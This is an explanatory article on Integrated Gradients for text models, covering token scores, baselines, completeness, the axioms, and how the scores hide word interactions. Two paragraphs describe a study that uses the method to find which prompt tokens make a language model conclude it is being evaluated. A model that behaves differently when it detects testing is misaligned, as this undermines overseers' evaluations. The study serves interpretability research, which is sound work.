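# Integrated Gradients for text models: token scores and the interactions they do not show

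## How Integrated Gradients scores the tokens of a sentence

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains one output of a neural network by dividing it among the parts of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the method its standard form. It applies to any network whose gradients a program can compute. In a text model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token receives a score that is positive if the token raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the sentence and its output on a reference input that represents the absence of text.

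An attribution assigns each of a network's input numbers its contribution to an output number, measured against a reference input, or baseline. The baseline comes from ordinary reasoning about causes, in which people compare what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. An attribution covers only one output number at a time. A classifier with three labels has three outputs, and a model that writes text has a new set at every step, so explaining a generated sentence requires repeating the attribution for each word, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

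### From words to vectors

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model treats as single units. Models use pieces because no list of whole words could cover every name and misspelling. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture outlines byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts from single characters and keeps joining the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words tend to end up as one token and rare words as several.

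Each token has an index in the vocabulary, say 4,117 for "bad". The index is only a label, so arithmetic on it is meaningless. IG shrinks an input towards the baseline and takes differences, so it needs inputs on which arithmetic is meaningful. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library Captum, gives this as the reason for working one layer further into the model, where each index is replaced with an embedding, a list of d numbers learned in training. A sentence of n tokens becomes a table with n rows and d columns. In Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, a worked example on film reviews, n is 100 and d is 50, so each review is represented by 5,000 numbers.

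Embedding entries vary continuously, so each has a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that entry moves slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the entry by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. A drawback of using embeddings is that a vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "bad" normally belongs to no word, although the model can still process it. Researchers disagree about how much this harms the scores; *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that it makes IG perform poorly on large language models.

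### Where a plain gradient fails

In a linear model the contribution of a feature is its coefficient times its value, and the coefficient is the gradient. An obvious extension to neural networks is to take the gradient at the actual input and multiply it by the input. Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the increase. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0.

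IG averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in output. The Stanford linguist Potts works through the same example for students in *Analysis methods in NLP*, and the two methods return 0 and 1 in his accompanying code.

Flat regions of this sort are common in trained text models. In an earlier preprint, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took an LSTM (a network that reads words one after another) trained to predict the next word of newspaper text. They scaled the embeddings of ten preceding words from zero up to full strength in 20 passages. In all but one, the probability of the next word started near zero, moved about in the middle and went flat as the words approached full strength. The consequence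 shows up in their scores for the prediction of "than" after "the shareholders claimed more":

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 |

The IG scores total 0.5322, close to the probability of 0.5307 that the model gave to "than", and "more" gets most of the credit, as an English speaker would expect. The plain gradients are tiny, and the one for "more" is negative. The two examples illustrate the flattening problem on real text, but they don't test accuracy, because the inventors picked them.

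### The formula

Write E for the embedding table of the sentence, E′ for that of the baseline and F for the chosen output. The entry for token i and dimension j is eᵢⱼ. Its IG score is

IGᵢⱼ = (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(E′ + α(E − E′)) / ∂eᵢⱼ] dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the model's input changes from the baseline to the sentence, passing through blends of the two. This series of inputs is the path, which in IG is a straight line. The integral is the average gradient with respect to the entry along the path, and the factor in front is the entry's total change from baseline to sentence.

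A human reader wants one number per token, so the usual next step is to add up each row of the table:

sᵢ = Σⱼ IGᵢⱼ

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) defines a word's score as the sum of the values that belong to it, and Seldon's example does the same with 50 values per word. If a word consists of several tokens, its score is the sum of their scores.

Adding is the right operation because of a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢⱼ (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × ∂F/∂eᵢⱼ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output. Integrating it term by term gives the IG scores. The two must agree:

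Σᵢ sᵢ = F(E) − F(E′)

The result holds for essentially all the networks in use, because it allows for the isolated kinks that ReLU produces. It also means that each token score is a share of the change in output from baseline to sentence, in the same units as the output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) relies on this to interpret each score as a token's share of the total effect of inserting a prompt, with negative scores for tokens that work against the target.

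Two papers that both report "IG scores" may be reporting different quantities, because some do not simply sum each token's row. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) forms word scores with either the mean or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the summed squares. The mean is the sum divided by d, so it changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of tokens. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output, and the scores no longer add up to a meaningful total. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) sums the row but then takes absolute values before pooling tokens into longer stretches of text, which also removes the sign.

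### The computation in order

The first step is to choose which model output to explain. The 2017 definition assumes a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability, whereas Madsen and colleagues write the method for logits, the raw scores that a model's last step converts into probabilities. A probability also changes when the logit of another label changes, so token scores computed from a probability mix evidence for one answer with evidence against the others. For a model that writes text, one must also choose which token to explain. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), a study of people listening to stories, used the logit of the word that came next in the story. If that word spanned several tokens, the study used only the first, or the second if the first was an empty string.

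Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and gives a model output near zero. For text, they recommend embeddings of all zeros. They argue that training leaves unimportant words with small vectors, so zero is the limiting case of unimportance, but they concede that no real text has such embeddings. Other common choices are padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a fixed length, and mask tokens, which stand in for hidden words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens and the average embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token on a model that learned by filling in masks, and argues that models trained only to predict the next token have no comparable learned state for missing information. Which baseline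 gives the best scores is an empirical question, but every choice affects their total, because the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the sentence and its output on the baseline, F(E′).

Some tokens, such as the markers for the start and end of a text, carry no content. The simplest treatment is to keep them unchanged in the baseline. Their displacement is then zero, so their scores are zero, and completeness still holds for the other tokens.

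The program now builds m intermediate inputs, moving all tokens at once. When α is 0.3, every embedding, including those of "not" and "bad", is 30% of the way from its baseline to its real value. The straight path therefore never includes an input in which "bad" is at full strength while "not" is still absent.

At each intermediate input the program computes the gradients, and their average replaces the integral:

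IGᵢⱼ ≈ (eᵢⱼ − e′ᵢⱼ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(E′ + (k/m)(E − E′)) / ∂eᵢⱼ

A simple loop around a machine-learning library's ordinary gradient function computes the average gradient. The method then multiplies this average by the displacement and sums the result over each token's dimensions. In the teaching version by Potts, the position of a bracket makes the loop correct only for a baseline of zero.

The last step is to check completeness by comparing the total of the scores with the change in output. For the one-variable function above, five steps evaluate the gradient at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is 20% less than the actual change of 1. Twenty-five steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps brought the approximation to within 5% in practice, and they advise developers to make this check and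 use more steps if the two values disagree. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attribute to the model being highly nonlinear.

Step counts in later work on text mostly fall within that wider range. Captum's tutorial uses 500 steps on a small sentiment classifier and gets gaps below 0.001. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on large language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged at about 500 steps, but a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 for it. In *XU-RS* (2026), 512 points were enough for 123 of 128 reference inputs, and the other five needed 2,048.

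A failed completeness check proves that the approximation is bad, but a passed check is weaker evidence that it is good. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness equals the numerical error of the integral. This is the error in the total, so an overestimate for one token can cancel an underestimate for another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found a way to calculate IG exactly for certain networks and compared the results with the usual approximation. With the number of steps that the 2017 paper recommends, the approximate scores differed from the exact ones by 25–45% on average. Those networks classified small images, so the figures may not apply to text, but errors can cancel there too.

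Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, used Integrated Gradients to study which parts of a prompt lead a language model to conclude that it is being tested. They had two Phi-3 models label prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and used the difference between the logits of the two answers as the output. They averaged the gradients over 50 steps from a baseline of zeros, multiplied them by the embeddings (with a zero baseline, the displacement is the embedding itself), and summed over dimensions. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and roughly 45% in the larger one.

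Singh and Chaudhary set the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero so that only the prompt itself would receive scores. This discards any share the instructions had, so the remaining scores need not add up to the change in the logit difference. Keeping the instructions fixed in the baseline would have avoided the problem. Singh and Chaudhary also take the flatter spread of scores in the larger model as a sign that it parses the context as a whole. The scores are not enough to show this, because many small effects of separate words would also produce a flat spread.

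### Question types and translations

The 2017 paper applies IG to text twice. In the first application, Sundararajan and colleagues trained a classifier on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about tables, to predict whether a question calls for a number, a date, a text string, or a yes or no. Older systems used handwritten rules based on trigger phrases for this task. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to see whether IG could recover such rules from a trained network and find new ones. They used the all-zero embedding as the baseline.

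The highlighted words largely matched the familiar rules, such as "how many" pointing to a numeric answer. They also suggested a new rule, that questions containing "total number" want a number. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", however, the name "charles" triggered a yes/no answer, though nothing about the name justifies that. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" counts this as an undesirable correlation. The prediction was correct, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the problem.

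The second application was an LSTM-based translation system, where Integrated Gradients attributed the probability of each output token to the input tokens. The baseline set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. The resulting scores aligned the two sentences. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", the scores for "und" fell mostly on "and" and those for "morgen" mostly on "morning".

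The authors judge the scores by eye, on nine questions and one translated sentence, by whether they agree with known rules or make intuitive sense. They argue for the method from axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method. The "charles" case is persuasive as a way to generate suspicions about a model. Confirming that the model relies on the name would take a further experiment, such as swapping it for another, and the paper describes none.

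### Effects that belong to several words

"How many" poses a different difficulty because the trigger is a phrase, but IG scores "how" and "many" separately. High scores for both could mean that each word points to a numeric answer on its own, or that neither has much effect without the other.

The difference has a precise measure. For two tokens, with every other token at the baseline, the interaction is

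f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The interaction between two words is the part of their joint effect left over after subtracting their separate effects. Suppose a sentiment model outputs a logit for "positive", and its input is the two-word review "Not bad". With made-up numbers, let the output be 0 for the empty baseline, −0.5 for "not" alone, −2 for "bad" alone and +1 for both. The separate effects sum to −2.5, but the two words together raise the output by 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − (−2.5) = 3.5, which is larger in magnitude than either separate effect and opposite in sign to both.

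Whether two words interact depends partly on which output the analyst chose to explain. If two words each add 2 to a logit whose baseline value is 0, regardless of the other word, their interaction in logits is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Converted to probabilities, the four outputs are about 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, and the interaction is about −0.28, because the first word alone already raises the probability to 0.88 and leaves the second little room to raise it further. A claim about interactions therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it concerns logits or probabilities.

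In the "Not bad" example, completeness requires the scores of the two words to total +1. If IG left out the interaction, they would total −2.5. The interaction's contribution of 3.5 is therefore included in the scores, divided between "not" and "bad", but IG gives only each word's total. A different model, in which the two words acted independently and contributed those same totals, would have the same scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two models.

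Sundararajan and colleagues knew of the limitation from the beginning. Their 2016 preprint gives the example of a molecule that binds to a site only if certain atoms and certain bonds occur together, and states that attributions "have no way to represent these interactions". They thought this was inherent in the task and affected any method that credits individual input features. Their 2017 paper proposes no separate method for scoring interactions. Its conclusion claims some progress on the relative importance of input features, but acknowledges that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features", nor the logic that the network employs. Researchers who want scores for both single tokens and interactions still tend to compute them separately. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes its single-token scores from IG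 and its scores for pairs of tokens from another technique, based on the model's attention maps.

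## What the mathematics says happens to an interaction

IG divides each interaction among the tokens that take part in it, and the formula fixes each token's share. In the simplest case, the model's output is the product x₁x₂ and the baseline is zero for both inputs. Changing either input alone leaves the output at zero, so the whole output is interaction. The gradient with respect to x₁ equals the value of the second input, which is αx₂ at point α on the path from the baseline to the input. The average of αx₂ as α runs from 0 to 1 is x₂/2, and multiplying it by the displacement x₁ gives a score of x₁x₂/2. By symmetry, x₂ gets the same score, so each input gets half of the interaction.

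Unequal powers lead to unequal shares. For x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, the gradient with respect to x₁ at the point α is a × αᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ × x₁ᵃ⁻¹x₂ᵇ. The integral of αᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/(a+b), and multiplying by x₁ restores the missing power:

score of x₁ = a/(a+b) × x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ

score of x₂ = b/(a+b) × x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that when any number of inputs are multiplied together, each input's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, IG gives 100/101 of the output to x₁, which they find equitable because x₁ appears in the product a hundred times.

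They contrast this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that many attribution methods use. It switches the features from baseline to real value one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls its expected marginal contribution. The Shapley value gives x₁ and x₂ half each, whatever the exponents.

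The splitting rule also applies to many functions that are not single products. Where a smooth network's Taylor series around the baseline converges, the network is a sum of such products, and its IG scores are the sums of the terms' scores. ReLU networks have kinks, so they have no such series, but replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation removes the kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the smoothed network's scores approach those of the original as the approximation tightens, provided the path does not run along a kink.

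The equal division of x₁x₂ depends on the straight path as well as the model. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, draw the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as a curve inside a square. The score of x₁ is the area under the curve, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. A straight line cuts the square in half, so each input gets half the total. A path that raised x₁ from 0 to 1 before changing x₂ would have no area under it, so x₂ would get the entire total.

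### Two models with the same scores

Let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and define b the same way for "bad". The following two models score the review "Not bad". Model f resembles the earlier example, but its interaction is 3 instead of 3.5 to keep the numbers round. Model g has no interaction.

f = −0.5n − 2b + 3nb

g = n − 0.5b

| Words present | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
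| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | −0.5 | 1 |
| "bad" only | −2 | −0.5 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Along the path, n and b both rise evenly from 0 to 1, so each averages 0.5. The gradient of f with respect to n is −0.5 + 3b, which averages −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. The gradient with respect to b is −2 + 3n, which averages −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. The scores are therefore +1 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". The gradients of g are constant at 1 and −0.5, so its scores are the same. Completeness holds in both cases, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

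The two models respond differently when a word is removed. Removing "not" lowers the output of f from 0.5 to −2, but lowers the output of g only to −0.5. Removing "bad" raises the output of g by 0.5, as its score of −0.5 suggests, but lowers the output of f by 1, even though "bad" has a negative score in f too.

The pair is not a lucky coincidence. For any number c, the model

(1 − c/2)n − (0.5 + c/2)b + c × nb

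has the same two scores. Setting c to 3 gives f and setting it to 0 gives g. With c at −3 the model is 2.5n + b − 3nb, in which both words are positive on their own and get in each other's way. The scores are compatible with an interaction of any size and either sign.

Conversely, two models can agree on every combination of words and still get different scores. If we replace 3nb in f with 3nb², none of the four outputs changes, because b is either 0 or 1 in a real text and so b² equals b. But the two models differ on the blends between baseline and input, so the splitting rule now gives a third of the interaction to "not" and two-thirds to "bad". The scores become +0.5 for "not" and 0 for "bad", even though "bad" lowers the output by 2 on its own and raises it by 1 next to "not".

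Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, work through a similar function, x₁ + x₁x₂², and also find that IG gives one-third of the interaction to x₁ and two-thirds to x₂. In their introduction, they follow common usage and describe single-feature scores as "omitting" interactions. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the scores capture interactions implicitly, which is a more exact description and is supported by their algebra.

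### More terms than scores

Counting shows how much the totals conceal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that once an analyst has chosen a baseline, every model breaks down in exactly one way into a constant plus a term for each group of features. Each term depends only on the features in its group and is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline. For a single token the term is the individual effect, and for two tokens it is the interaction as defined earlier. For three tokens it is what remains after subtracting all the smaller terms:

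f(1,2,3) − f(1,2) − f(1,3) − f(2,3) + f(1) + f(2) + f(3) − f(none)

A sentence of n tokens has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups of tokens, each with a possible term, but only n scores. "Not bad" has three possible terms and two scores, while a ten-token sentence has 1,023 possible terms and ten scores. Even without interactions among three or more tokens, the ten-token sentence could have 55 terms, ten for individual tokens and 45 for pairs. The scores cannot determine that many unknowns without further knowledge of the model.

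Someone who already knew that a model was additive could read its individual effects from the scores. An analyst could also run IG on shorter texts. For the text "bad" alone, completeness makes the score equal to the individual effect, which is −2 in f and −0.5 in g, so the scores distinguish the two models. But the analyst could get the same numbers without gradients, by subtracting each model's output on the baseline from its output on "bad".

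### What the axioms guarantee

The case for IG rests largely on axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have. Sundararajan and colleagues list five besides completeness. They call the dummy axiom a second part of sensitivity, but "dummy", the name used in economics, is clearer.

| Axiom | Requirement | Consequence for token scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score | A word that changes the output by itself gets some credit |
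| Implementation invariance | Networks with equal outputs on all inputs have equal scores | The internal wiring of a network makes no difference |
| Linearity | The scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores | Averaging two classifiers averages their scores |
| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend scores zero | A word that the model ignores gets no credit |
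| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, have equal scores | Words with the same role and the same values share equally |

These properties rule out faults found in other attribution methods. Plain gradients violate sensitivity wherever the output has flattened. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance because they replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not hold, when passing backwards through the layers. Training can produce the same function with different parameter values, so these methods could explain two functionally identical models differently.

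Four of the axioms together force a method to include interactions in the word scores, and none of the axioms requires it to show them. For the term 3nb in f, completeness requires the method to distribute all 3 units. The two words are interchangeable in the product and have equal values, so symmetry gives each of them 1.5. Dummy and completeness assign the term −0.5n entirely to "not" and −2b entirely to "bad", and linearity adds everything up to +1 and −0.5. The same reasoning gives +1 and −0.5 for g. Any method that satisfies these four axioms, including the Shapley value, must therefore give f and g the same scores.

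### The uniqueness claim and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims to distinguish IG from other attribution methods. The first is that only path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second is that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both.

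The claim about path methods came from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on sharing a project's cost among its users. In Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and no user's share can be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that a network's output can go down as well as up, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. This admits paths that double back, moving some feature away from its final value for part of the way. Such paths satisfy all four axioms, but they can give a feature a negative score even in a model where raising any feature never lowers the output. An average of paths that never double back cannot do this, so the theorem does not carry over to networks.

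The repair by Lundstrom and colleagues adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving features towards their real values never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average over routes that never backtrack. These include IG, which uses one route, and the Shapley value, which averages over one route for each ordering of the features.

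Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the claim about symmetry. The symmetry axiom applies only if two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so a method can use the straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others without violating the axiom. They admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. The gap still matters for text because two entries of an embedding table will rarely be exactly equal, and the axiom does not apply where they differ.

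Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same after a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This requirement forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs and baselines. Among methods that use a single path without backtracking, only IG satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry.

They also give three characterisations that do not assume a path:

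- Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality single out IG. Proportionality concerns models that depend only on the sum of their inputs. With a baseline of zero, it requires each score to be proportional to the value of its input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had proposed a similar set of axioms, but its proof had the same flaw as the 2017 argument.
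- Completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity do the same for smooth models. Under symmetric monotonicity, if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too. The comparison may run across two models.
- The splitting rule for products, together with a continuity condition on Taylor approximations, also determines IG on smooth models.

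These results give IG a firm justification, but only for readers who accept the additional axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. The characterisation by the splitting rule is the most revealing for interactions, because it means that anyone who accepts IG also accepts a particular way of dividing them.

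### A disagreement over the minimum

An example in Sundararajan and colleagues' original paper shows how much the choice of division matters. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 3), which gives an output of 1. If either input is set to zero, the output is 0, so the whole output is again interaction.

Along the straight path, the inputs are α and 3α. Because x₁ is always the smaller, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ throughout, so IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because whichever input is added second raises the output from 0 to 1.

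Sundararajan and colleagues call x₁ the critical variable but consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Giving x₁ all the credit is right if someone wants to know which input currently limits the output, since a small change in x₂ would do nothing. But if the question is whether the output depends on x₂ being there, a score of 0 is misleading, because removing x₂ would reduce the output to 0. A zero score from IG therefore doesn't show that a token is irrelevant, even in a model with only two inputs. At the input (1, 1), IG is undefined because the path runs along the kink where x₁ equals x₂, and the partial derivatives don't exist there.

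The objections to the Shapley value are mostly practical. The number of cases in an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas IG needs a few hundred gradient calls. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that mixtures of real and baseline features would be unlike anything in the network's training data. IG's blended embeddings may have much the same problem.

### Interactions on different output scales

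The earlier pair of words, each adding 2 to a baseline logit of 0, do not interact in logits but have an interaction of about −0.28 in probability. Each word's IG score is 2 in logits. In probability, each word alone would raise the output by 0.38 but scores only 0.24, because IG splits the negative interaction equally between the two words.

Moving the baseline logit to −4 makes the interaction positive. The probability is then 0.02 with neither word, 0.12 with either one and 0.50 with both. The interaction is about +0.28 because the first word moves the model to a region where the second has more effect. Each word's IG score is again 0.24, so a reader who saw only the scores could not tell whether the words reinforce each other or overlap. This model, a sigmoid applied to a sum, is an ordinary logistic classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues use one to illustrate the symmetry axiom.

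### An impossibility theorem

There is a more general obstacle to using scores to predict how a model would respond to a changed input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves by up to some distance δ. For example, the first might be that the output rises with the feature, and the second that it falls. The specificity of this test is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the probability that the user switches to the second hypothesis when the second is true. Each probability is for the worst case among the models that fit the true hypothesis.

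The theorem has these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete. It is also linear in a limited sense: in a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature varies continuously around its actual value, and the baseline places some weight outside the neighbourhood of radius δ. With a single baseline, as in standard IG, the baseline value must lie more than δ away.
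- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as either hypothesis describes inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Specificity is then at most 1 − sensitivity, which is what random guessing achieves.

An example with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model outputs x. Another rises from 0 with a slope of 1.5 until it reaches 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at the input. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. From the input, a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output but lowers the second's. The proof generalises this by showing that, whatever the model does near the input, changing it further away can produce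 any chosen score.

The theorem holds even with one feature, so it does not depend on interactions. This problem is separate from the one that f and g illustrate, although in both cases models with equal scores respond differently to a change. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so training may still produce models whose scores are informative, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples. In almost all cases, IG and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, were close to random guessing at predicting both whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. None of the datasets was text, and the tests concerned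 small changes to numerical features, so the results do not establish how well IG predicts the effect of deleting a word.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, which has ten features, detecting a 1% change in the output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, assuming a limit on how steeply the model can change. For "not bad", however, running the model on "bad" alone is enough to tell f from g.

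### The case for Integrated Gradients

The strongest theoretical defence of IG concerns its choice of path. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post by an AI safety organisation, calls IG "a decent attribution method" for measuring how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. The post adds to the standard axioms a requirement that attributions stay consistent when the coordinates change. The numbers inside a hidden layer form a vector, and the choice of axes for describing it is largely arbitrary. If an analyst rotates the axes until one of them points along the vector, that axis should get all the credit, because the others are at zero. The straight path stays on this axis, but any other path leaves it and can assign credit to inactive directions. The post relies on Friedman's theorem, so its argument also needs the positivity axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues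 added.

Coordinate consistency is an advantage for text because a token's embedding has no natural axes, and rotating the axes within it does not change the sum of its IG values. But this property does not help distinguish f from g, because IG already uses the straight path for both. If one rotated the axes across the two words so that a single axis pointed towards "not bad" as a whole, that axis would score 0.5 in both models and the words would have no separate scores.

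Apollo Research's post also uses "interaction" in a different sense, to mean the strength of a connection between two layers. The purpose was to sort connections into strong and weak ones, without describing what they compute. In the comments, one person argues that attributions do not need completeness and doubts that any sensible method can have it. The reply is that scores without some such bound hardly count as attributions. The "not bad" example partly supports the commenter, because completeness forces a method to assign the interaction to individual words.

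The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques, makes a bolder recommendation. It describes IG as particularly valuable for language models "where token interactions are complex", on the grounds that IG satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance. IG satisfies both axioms on f and g and still gives them the same scores, so these axioms cannot justify the recommendation. The entry more accurately lists as a limitation that clear insights are hard to obtain where several tokens contribute collectively.

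Multiplying the plain gradient by the input distinguishes f from g, although its scores for f have the wrong total. It scores "not" at 2.5 and "bad" at 1 in f, which adds up to 3.5 for an output of 0.5, because both scores include the full interaction of 3. IG counts the interaction once, so its scores add up to the output. But 2.5 and 1 are exactly how much the output of f falls when the corresponding word is deleted, because f is linear in each word while the other stays fixed. For g, the same calculation gives 1 and −0.5.

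## Methods that add pair and phrase scores to Integrated Gradients

A score for each pair of words is enough to tell f from g, since f has an interaction of 3 between "not" and "bad" and g has none. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) obtain pair scores by applying IG to itself, a method they call Integrated Hessians (IH) after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The IG score of "not" depends on the whole input, so applying IG to that score measures how much each word contributed to it. IH works on any architecture that a program can differentiate twice, whereas several earlier methods for finding interactions work only on particular kinds of network.

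### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores

For now, we treat the input as a list of numbers, where xᵢ is one of them and x′ᵢ is its baseline value. The IG score of xᵢ, φᵢ(x), is the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the integral of the gradient over the positions α on the path.

To find how much another number xⱼ contributed to φᵢ, the method moves the input along the path a second time. Call the position on this second pass β. At each position the method takes the derivative of φᵢ with respect to xⱼ, and two factors come out. The displacement in front of the integral has shrunk to β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which supplies a factor β. Inside the integral, f receives the displacement of xⱼ scaled down by α, so the chain rule supplies a factor α. Integrating over β and multiplying by the displacement of xⱼ gives the pair score:

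Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

The second derivative in this formula is how fast the slope in xᵢ changes with xⱼ. It is zero everywhere in an additive model. In smooth networks, the order of differentiation does not matter, so Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ.

A simpler method would take the second derivative at the actual input and skip the path. For f this gives 3, which is correct. But it fails wherever the output has flattened out, for the same reason the plain gradient does.

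The self term Γᵢᵢ is the contribution of a number to its own score. Here xᵢ appears both in front of the integral and inside it, so the product rule adds a term with a first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ [∂f / ∂xᵢ] dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²f / ∂xᵢ²] dα dβ

with both derivatives taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′).

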